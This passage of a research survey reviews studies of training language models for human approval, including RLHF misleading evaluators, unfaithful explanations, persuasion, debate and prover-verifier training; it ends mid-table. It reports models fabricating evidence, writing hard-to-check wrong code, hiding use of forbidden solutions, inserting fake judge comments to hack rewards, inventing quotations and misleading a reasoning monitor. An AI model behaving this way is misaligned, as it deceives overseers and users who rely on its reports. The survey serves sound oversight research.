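By choosing based on ratings, the developer would have lost at most about 2 points of accuracy, and none in two experiments. That is a smaller loss than the ratings of individual answers would suggest. People in Kim's study couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one when they saw an explanation alone, but they rightly preferred explanations with sources to bare answers.

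In the experiments by Kim and by Palod, people accepted wrong answers 9 to 11 percentage points more often with the highest-rated kind of support than with the safest kind. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this because people also accepted more right answers. A developer's choice of the highest-rated kind would therefore be fine for a trivia app but questionable for a system that recommends drug doses.

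## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval for their explanations

To find out what a model learns when it is rewarded for winning approval, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with paid human evaluators, and other researchers often cite the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. That evidence is weaker than it looked in 2024, because a later check of the code found serious problems with one of the study's two tasks.

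### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* is whether an output is correct, the *human reward* is the judgment of one person with limited time, and the *training reward* is an automatic score that imitates such judgments. RLHF directly raises the training reward. Developers hope correctness will rise with it, but they usually see only the human judgments.

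In the question-answering task, each question is about a text of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chooses between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argues for its choice. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

The researchers tried two training rewards for question answering. One was a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments for answers. The other was a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI systems. For programming, the researchers first watched how people check programs and found that people write 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. Passing those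 tests had a correlation of 0.59 with a person's verdict, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). The correlation between actual correctness and a person's verdict was only 0.49.

After the model was trained, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged its answers. They had the full text and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges in both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

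| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each row. Chance is unlikely to explain increases of 18 to 24 points in samples of that size. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing.

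The student evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after training. They spent 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 for the earlier programs, and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs now had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators couldn't find the mistakes by reading the code and had to rely on their tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its mistake was easier to find.

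When answering the questions, the model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense. It also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. Kim's participants had used contradictions like these to catch Theta's mistakes, and Wen's training made such contradictions rarer without making the answers more accurate.

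### A judge who never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reran this experiment's code for the questions with the general reward and got the same pattern, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. The trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question was.

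The likely cause was that the models lacked some or all of the story. During training, both reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The model that wrote the arguments received only about the first 480 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 88.6% of them insufficient. Wen's paper does not discuss the missing text, although an appendix table lists only the question and the answer options as training inputs.

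The model rarely had a way to determine the answer, and the judge could never check it, whereas the judge in Bob's case at least had a window. The model could therefore hardly become more accurate, and almost the only way to earn a higher score was to produce a more convincing argument.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, had the model write its reasoning before its answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. This time, training for approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

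Most of the gain in accuracy came from the story. When the researchers removed it but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They say reward hacking had already disappeared without the story, because they define it as the reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition is rather lenient, because if the reward rose while the model was still guessing, the model had learned only to win approval.

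Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from the original team, who defend the set-up as realistic because popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and human raters don't have time to check long articles. They have a point about the raters. A text of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words per minute, and Wen's evaluators had three minutes. But hiding the text from the model as well is hard to defend, because a developer who wanted correct answers would surely let the model read it. In the earlier debate experiments that inspired this set-up, judges without the text had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

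Chandna and colleagues did not hire human evaluators, so their rerun leaves Wen's most worrying finding untested. Their model's remaining wrong answers might still have become more convincing. Even so, users could have accepted fewer wrong answers overall, because the share of answers that were wrong fell from 51% to 28%. If people accepted wrong answers at the same rates as in Wen's experiment with the general reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, they would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers before training and 20 after.

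The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The training reward also imitated fairly well how people check programs. This is one experiment with ten evaluators and a small model, but it shows that training for approval can make errors harder to find.

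### Reasons that the text doesn't reveal

A judge given the whole story can check the model's answer, but not how the model reached it. *Truthful or Fabricated* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) presents two tests of faithfulness based on this gap.

In "Math Book", Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gets a multiple-choice algebra problem and a "book" of three problems, two of them solved. One of the solutions is for the problem it has to answer. The instructions forbid using the solutions, and the model has to write out its reasoning before answering.

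A reward model then scores the response using only the instructions and the response's text. Ferreira and colleagues found that it scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones, but lowered the score of a correct answer if the reasoning mentioned using the solutions. A model can therefore get the highest scores by copying the answer and describing a calculation it did not rely on.

To see whether the model was copying, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with one for an unrelated problem. Before any selection, this lowered the accuracy of the model's single most likely response by 18.1 percentage points but changed how often the model admitted using the solutions by only 1.6 points, so the model was already using them without saying so.

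The paper then applied best-of-16 selection with a larger reward model as the judge. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Most of the rise in accuracy probably came from better mathematics rather than more copying. Removing the relevant solution lowered accuracy by 18.8 points with one candidate and 15.0 with 16, which implies that selection raised accuracy from about 56% to 79% even when there was nothing to copy. The fall in admissions amounts to only two or three responses on a test of 254 problems. Admissions were already rare before selection, and selection did not make them more common.

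The second test, "BiasQA", gives clearer evidence of harm. The model completes a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker by choosing "his" or "her", and is told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. With best-of-16 selection, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%. When the researchers replaced the profession with a neutral word such as "person", the share stayed at about half. The effect of the profession nearly tripled, from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned its influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

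### Showing the judge what the answer depended on

Ferreira and colleagues address this by giving the reward model the evidence it lacks. They run the model again with the forbidden information removed. If the answer changes, they add an acknowledgment to the original response before the reward model scores it. In Math Book, it reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." This resembles the earlier test with Bob's calendar, except that the reward model now receives the result.

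A simple version adds the confession whenever the two answers differ. A targeted version adds it only when the original answer was correct (or stereotyped, in BiasQA) and the new one is not. The targeted version is less prone to false alarms, but it requires the developer to know the right answers.

With best-of-16 selection, the targeted version closed 41% (Math Book) and 71% (BiasQA) of the gap between having the forbidden information and not having it. The paper prints the same name for both versions, but the simple version appears to have closed only 9% and 32%.

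The researchers also used the reward models to train Llama. Llama wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the researchers used *direct preference optimization* to train it to prefer the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the forbidden information was present, and the explanation didn't mention it. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when the model gives its single most likely response.

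| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Smaller reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Smaller reward model, simple repair | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Smaller reward model, targeted repair | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Larger reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Larger reward model, simple repair | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Larger reward model, targeted repair | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Ordinary training clearly made explanations less faithful only in BiasQA with the larger reward model. When the majority answer from 16 samples was used, training raised the unfaithful share in Math Book from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. In BiasQA, training raised it from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but lowered it to 9.8% with the smaller one. The harm from training evidently depends on the reward model. The repair roughly halved the problem in most of the BiasQA comparisons but helped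 little in Math Book.

Noise may be one reason for the weak result in Math Book. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem with or without the book. In 21% of cases (0.7 × 0.3), it will get the problem right with the book and wrong without it, and the repair will wrongly count this as copying. The table uses the same comparison to count unfaithful explanations, so part of the 24.8% before training could also be due to chance.

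The repair also does little to reward honesty. It adds the confession whether or not the response already contained one, so a model that admits using the solutions can lose as many marks as one that hides it. The main incentive is to stop using the solutions, which is good if the instructions forbid it. But the method would not teach a model to explain faithfully the reasons it is allowed to use.

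Finally, developers have to know in advance which information to remove. In this experiment the researchers knew because they had planted it. They suggest that another language model could look for sensitive information and rewrite the prompt without it. But that model would need a list of what to look for, and a real system may rely on something nobody thought to list.

Another approach is to have a second model monitor the written reasoning during training and penalize anything suspicious. Ferreira and colleagues report that Baker and colleagues (2025) tried this and that the model learned to write reasoning that misled the monitor. Both the monitor and the reward model in Math Book could judge only what was in the text.

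### Training for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured approval and accuracy on a much larger scale. In this experiment, 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and each model was instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

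Approval here means a change of opinion, not a rating of an explanation. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, then used it to select the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates for each reply (best-of-n selection). In a separate condition, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The first two rows of the table show the effects of these methods on two open Llama models.

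| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
| Telling a Llama model to use made-up information | −0.73 points (not significant) | −2.51 points |

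Selecting for persuasion reduced accuracy only slightly. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is far larger, but OpenAI does not disclose how it trained them, so nobody outside the company can say whether training for approval caused it.

The most persuasive models won people over by making more claims, not by making false ones in particular. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion, and selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. When the researchers instructed the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A model that must produce 25 supporting claims in a few minutes presumably includes some that it would otherwise have left out.

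Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the false claims contributed to persuasion. Llama was no more persuasive when it was told to make things up. Across all the conditions, false claims did not predict persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. This suggests that a developer could penalize false claims without making a model much less convincing.

It is harder to say whether the listeners were worse informed, because the study did not test what they knew afterwards. At the rates above, somebody talking to the fact-focused GPT-4o would hear at least 15 true claims and 9 false ones, compared with at most 8 true and about 2 false under other instructions. Either the extra true claims or the extra false ones could have had the larger effect.

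The models in the persuasion experiment also couldn't choose which side to argue, so they couldn't earn approval by switching to a better answer, as a system that explains its own answers can. The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain too. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, but the comparison covered only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o.

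The same selection method worked less well on commercial models, adding only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. As in the earlier score model, selection helps only when the candidates differ.

### What reward models score highly

The reward models in these experiments gave high scores for dense claims and for not mentioning forbidden sources. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues list several other features that commonly earn high scores, including length, agreement with the user, politeness, tidy formatting and an authoritative tone. They call these "survivor features" because they survive when a developer combines many human preferences into a single score. A model can also add them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

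Some of these preferences come directly from people. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model to score well on a reward model fitted to votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website. The trained model wrote longer, lower-quality answers.

Training can make a model write long explanations almost every time, even if no rater has more than a slight preference for them. In the psychology experiments, a randomly chosen rating of a long explanation was higher than a randomly chosen rating of a short one only 53% of the time. Suppose a reward model learns exactly that preference between two equally good explanations, and so scores the long one 0.12 higher. If a model starts out writing each version half the time, training with a drift penalty β of 0.05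 would raise the long version to about 92% of its answers.

A system that always agrees with the user does more damage than one that pads its explanations. A padded explanation can still contain something useful, but a system that always agrees is right exactly as often as the user already was, so its explanations cannot improve the user's decisions, however satisfying they are. This agreement is also hard to detect from ratings, because most users will think the system got the answer right.

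Some biases come from the reward model, which is trained to predict ratings, rather than from the raters. Wang and colleagues point out that training pushes a model towards unusual outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's own training data. The reward model's scores for such outputs are unreliable, and training favours the outputs it scores too highly. Replacing human raters with another AI system changes the judge's biases but doesn't remove them.

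Averaging the scores of several reward models does not remove the biases they share, just as averaging the scores of human judges does not remove theirs. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Other researchers have adjusted scores to cancel the effect of length, but they had to know about that bias first.

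### When training for approval makes answers more accurate

Accuracy rose in Chandna's corrected experiment (from 49% to 72%) and, by implication, in Math Book without the relevant solution (from about 56% to 79%). In both cases, the reward model had learned from general preferences and was not trained specifically to grade the task. Ordinary preferences therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about correctness, at least when the judge has what it needs to check the answer. The judge needs the story to check an answer about it, while an algebra problem already includes all the necessary information.

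BiasQA shows that access to the whole problem isn't always enough. The reward model could read the whole sentence about the toolmaker, but nothing in it settled which pronoun was right, so there was no evidence to counter the stereotype. The time available also matters. Wen's evaluators had the story but not the 15 minutes needed to read it, whereas a reward model can process the whole text for every answer and may in that respect be a better judge than the people it imitates.

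The 4.89-point gain in accuracy from imitating persuasive conversations in Hackenburg's study probably has a different cause. Many of the conversations that the Llama models imitated came from GPT-4o, which may have been more accurate. If so, the improvement came from copying a better model, and choosing its most persuasive conversations contributed little.

Approval can also fail to rise when a model becomes more accurate. Wen and colleagues trained another set of models by rewarding them only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but people's approval on a sample of 160 problems rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the training had not rewarded good arguments, so the model's explanations were unconvincing and people often said they were unsure. A developer who chose between the models by approval alone could have rejected the more accurate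 one.

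## Scoring explanations by testing the listener or adding an opponent

Rewarding a system only for right answers gives it no reason to explain them well. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score explanations that don't rely only on how good they seem. Some methods test what a listener learns from the explanation, and others have a second AI system argue against it. Christiano also suggested training systems to explain things as people do, so that they gain nothing by making their explanations more appealing than a person's.

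### Rewarding explanations that teach

An explanation can be scored by testing the listener instead of asking a judge to rate it. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Learning to Scaffold* with a *teacher* model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. An explainer gives each word in a review a weight, which is supposed to reflect how much the word affected the teacher's label. A *student* model learns to predict the teacher's labels.

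Training alternates between the student and the explainer. The student learns to reduce the sum of its errors in predicting the teacher and β times the mismatch between the words it relies on and the words the explanation highlights. The explainer then adjusts its weights to reduce the student's errors on new reviews, which the student labels without seeing explanations.

That last condition stops the explainer from simply revealing the labels. If the student saw explanations during the exam, the explainer could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The student would then get every label right without learning anything about how the teacher classifies reviews.

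The table shows how often the student predicted the teacher's label correctly.

| Explanations during training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Best of five standard methods | 84.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained to teach | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

With explanations trained to teach, the student learned as much from 500 reviews as from 2,000 with the best standard method. Some standard explanations made the student worse. With 1,000 reviews, one common method lowered its accuracy from 83% to 81%.

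The trained explanations were also closer than the standard ones to the reasons people give, although the training did not reward this. This is good evidence that plausible explanations can also be informative, at least for film reviews, where people and models probably rely on many of the same words.

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained an explainer to convey an image classifier's label to a listener who can't see the image. The explainer lists a few claims about the image, for example that a chest X-ray shows fluid in the lungs, and the listener has to infer the label from them. The researchers rank candidate lists by the share of claims that are true of the image plus α times the probability the listener gives the classifier's label. (True claims that something is absent can count for less.) They train the explainer to prefer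 the higher-ranked lists, retrain the listener on the new explanations and repeat. Listener models became more accurate on three sets of images, and the paper reports that the explanations also helped human readers.

The score needs its first term because a false claim can help a listener guess correctly. Suppose three true claims make the listener 60% sure of the classifier's label, and replacing one with a false claim makes the listener 95% sure. A score based only on the listener's success would rank the list with the false claim higher. With the first term included, that list still scores higher when α is 1 (1.62 to 1.60), but the true list scores higher when α is 0.5 (1.30 to 1.14).

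### Teaching to the test

An explainer can also help a listener pass an exam without conveying any understanding. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) mentions an extreme case, in which the explanation is a copy of all the numbers inside the model. A listener could then predict the model perfectly by running the copy.

ALMANACS is a simulatability benchmark designed to prevent less obvious shortcuts. GPT-4, acting as the listener, reads ten practice questions with the model's answers and explanations, then estimates how likely the model is to answer yes to a new question. The questions are about topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring, and have no agreed answer. If they were about calculus, a textbook would help the listener predict any model that is good at calculus, even though it contains no information about that particular model. The new questions also include details that never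 appeared in the practice questions, so the listener can't rely on similar cases.

None of the four kinds of explanation improved predictions overall. For one of the two small models tested, the average prediction error was 0.10 without explanations and between 0.09 and 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. The models' own written reasons were no better than the other kinds. GPT-4 did predict better when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be correct, so the poor results were probably due mostly to the explanations. Unlike the method of Fernandes and colleagues, none of the four was trained to produce explanations that teach.

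Even a well-designed exam may give high scores to unfaithful explanations. Listeners could predict the answers of the model that used Bob's swimming calendar without learning about the calendar, and an examiner who never moved a swimming session would miss the problem. Teneggi's check on truth would not detect unfaithful explanations either, because it compares the claims with the image, not with what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a list that mentions a white head and a yellow beak can be true and lead the listener to "gull" even though it leaves out the sea.

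Exams have one big advantage over ratings because asking more questions reduces their errors, while adding judges doesn't remove a bias the judges share. Suppose 100 equally good explanations each leave the listener able to answer 70% of questions. On a ten-question exam, there is a 94% chance that at least one explanation gets a perfect score by luck. With 1,000 questions, the highest score would be only about 74%. Long exams are practical when the listener is a model, but models gained far more from explanations than people did in Hong and Roth's study, so explanations that teach a model may not teach people.

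### Advisor games

Christiano's advisor games use an opponent instead of an exam. A friendly advisor, who wants the judge to do well, and an adversary, who wants her to do badly, each propose a decision, such as a diagnosis. The judge, a human who doesn't know which advisor is which, questions both and chooses. Christiano proposed calling an algorithm understandable if a friendly advisor using it can get the judge good results against any adversary. For example, a vision algorithm would be understandable if it could convince a blind person that its output was correct.

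He then found that the judge could succeed without understanding the diagnosis. Suppose she knows that some algorithm works, and the friendly adviser runs it. When the advisers disagree, she can ask both for the state of the computation at the halfway point, then repeat this within the half where their accounts first diverge. Even if the algorithm takes a trillion steps, about 40 such questions will narrow the disagreement to a single step that she can check by hand. She then knows which adviser ran the algorithm correctly, but not why the diagnosis is right. She also has to trust the algorithm, and the game was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

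Christiano considered several repairs but found none of them very satisfactory. The rules could limit what advisers record about their training, keep the judge from knowing anything about the algorithm, or make her use a simple procedure that works for many tasks. Researchers could also reject solutions that violate the spirit of the game.

In another strategy, the judge tests both advisers' models on fresh cases and trusts the one that does better. An adversary can defeat this with a model built to do well on the test and fail later. Exams for listeners have a similar weakness if the questions don't resemble the cases that matter. Christiano thought that favouring simpler models might help, since a model built to fail later is probably more complicated. But an adversary who found a slightly simpler model would still win.

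### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and each gets a reward if the judge chooses its answer. The systems still seek the judge's approval, but each now has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), one system recommends a holiday in Bali, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller could follow this exchange even if she hadn't thought of the passport herself.

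The paper also suggests that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who changes her mind when somebody points out a bias might reach better conclusions than she could alone, while one who welcomes anything that confirms her bias might become more biased. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability, although the paper presents this threshold as an intuition.

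Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right to people who can't check. The experts were mostly student debaters, who argued over questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The judges saw only the arguments and some short quotations that software had verified, not the stories themselves. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert.

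Later experiments used real subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, who judged claims about it with help from GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

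| Experiment | Judges' accuracy without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% (consultancy), 63.2% (debate) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% (consultancy), 41.3% (debate) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate beat consultancy by 9 or 10 points each time. The absolute results differ much more, as Khan's judges did nearly as well after a debate as people who had read the story (89%), while Carro's did only slightly better than guessing. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the expert and found no difference between debate and consultancy, perhaps because it argued less skilfully than their students.

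Carro's experiment is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their final accuracy is about −6 to +24 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left more room for improvement. The overall advantage in Rahman's study is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the advantage among sceptical judges was only 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

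Rahman's study does show how badly a lone expert can mislead judges. Among judges who were right at first and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end. Consultancy also left judges very overconfident. If we treat their confidence ratings as probabilities, their average squared error was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates it was 0.231.

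### Why persuasive debaters can help

Khan's experiments with model judges provide the best evidence that an opponent changes the effect of choosing arguments for the judge's approval. To make experts more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 arguments and kept the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. This made GPT-4-Turbo a less accurate judge when a consultant argued alone, but a more accurate one when two debaters argued against each other. In debates, the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one.

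The earlier score model, *q* + *b*, suggests a reason. Here *q* now measures how well the evidence supports an argument, and *b* is still the effect of the argument's pleasing features. A judge who hears a consultant accepts the answer if its score is high enough, so a larger *b* leads her to accept more wrong answers. A judge who hears a debate chooses the argument with the higher score. If both debaters are equally good at pleasing her, the two values of *b* cancel out, and she chooses the argument with the higher *q*.

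They won't cancel out if one debater is much more skilful, or if the judge already favours one answer, because then only one debater can appeal to what she believes. Palod's two-sided explanations lacked this competition, since neither side gained anything by winning.

Greater skill could help debate in another way. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A more capable expert should miss less as an honest debater but obscure evidence more effectively as a consultant.

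These experiments depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect it. Debate lets an honest expert present evidence, but the judge still needs some reason to trust that evidence.

### Debate with model judges

People can't judge millions of debates, so developers would have to use models as judges for much of the training. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance. Accuracy also fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and that drop was almost certainly not chance. The large drop for a weak judge fits the idea of a threshold, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at nearly the same accuracy and moved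 in opposite directions.

Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Benchmarks rank Opus 4.5 above all the judges in Carro's experiments, so if that ranking holds for these topics, having debaters better than the judge is not enough for debate to help.

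Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), used debate to train a model as well as to inform a judge. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the solver, answers a difficult mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judges the exchange eight times. If six of its verdicts favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

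Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments into its solutions that were made to look as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

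Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But having the judge compare two solutions side by side, as human raters often do, made it even easier to exploit than having it rate one at a time. Showing the judge a second solution evidently isn't enough if nobody has a reason to point out its flaws.

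The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, it won almost every exchange by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate while critics won with spurious objections.

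Even in Kenton's successful runs, the critic stopped acknowledging that correct solutions were correct, although its instructions told it to. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver write a rebuttal made this judge more reliable, but the solver then used capital letters and accusations. Debate made the answers more accurate but some of the explanations less accurate, so someone who read the critique to learn mathematics might be misinformed.

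### Training solutions that others can check

In debate, the judge compares competing arguments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller, weaker model, the *verifier*, could check one at a time. They call a solution *legible* if it is clear and easy to check. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role.

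Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover (*completeness*) and reject every wrong solution from a sneaky one (*soundness*). Training moves towards this in rounds. The verifier learns from known answers to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, including those by earlier sneaky provers, and the prover then trains against the improved verifier. In the formal version of the game, the helpful prover earns more for any correct solution than for any wrong one, however convincing, so it can't gain by giving up accuracy to be more persuasive. The verifier's approval only affects which correct solutions earn more.

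A model rewarded only for correct answers became accurate, but people with limited time had trouble checking its solutions. Prover-verifier training made the helpful prover's solutions clearer and better structured, and people judged whether they were correct more accurately. This is encouraging because the solutions became easier for people to follow even though the training used only a small model as the verifier.

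Training for legibility reduced accuracy, as the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. This loss is called a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid it, in which a separate model translates a finished solution into a form that is easier to check. The paper reports better legibility without a loss of accuracy, but the translations have not yet been tested on people.

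Prover-verifier training also produces a sneaky prover, whose wrong solutions fooled people more often as training went on. The method requires problems with known answers, which developers often lack when they most need explanations. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a solution can be legible without describing how the model reasoned.

### Imitating the explanations people give

Exams, debates and verifiers all reward a system for improving, which gives it an incentive to find weaknesses in the score. Christiano also proposed training a system to give the explanation a person would give. For example, a system learning to play Go would reproduce a human player's comments along with the moves. The player's comments would help it learn because they contain information that a record of moves may never show. The system's own comments could also reveal its mistakes, such as treating a group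 of stones as lost when it isn't.

Occasionally, the system would write out a move and a justification instead of playing. A human would do the same, and an evaluator would try to tell which was which. Training would reward the system for making the two hard to tell apart. It would not reward a justification more appealing than anything a person would write, because the evaluator could tell that it came from the system.

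This would stop selection from making rare errors common. If people blamed cold weather for Bob's refusals 5% of the time, a perfect imitator would also do so 5% of the time, compared with 96% under best-of-64 selection.

Christiano also described a version in which one system proposes a move and another objects to it. Neither system wins or loses, and both try to argue as a person would in their position. The evaluator sees the whole exchange. The second system is used only during training.

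The main difficulty is that imitating a person may be harder than doing the task. A system might learn to choose excellent moves long before it can write convincing human commentary on them. Christiano thought people could help by making themselves easier to imitate, but he wasn't sure this would be enough.

Imitation may also limit how good the system becomes. Kirchner's starting model had learned from mathematics that included human-written solutions. People found the starting model's solutions easier to check than those of the model trained only for correctness, but it solved fewer problems. If a system that plays better than any human had to justify its best moves in human terms, it might have to invent reasons, and its explanations would sound human but be unfaithful.

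### What each method needs from a judge

The methods make very different demands on the judge.

| Method | What the judge must be able to do | What else the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the listener | Nothing, if software can mark the answers | A listener who resembles the users, and questions the explainer can't anticipate |
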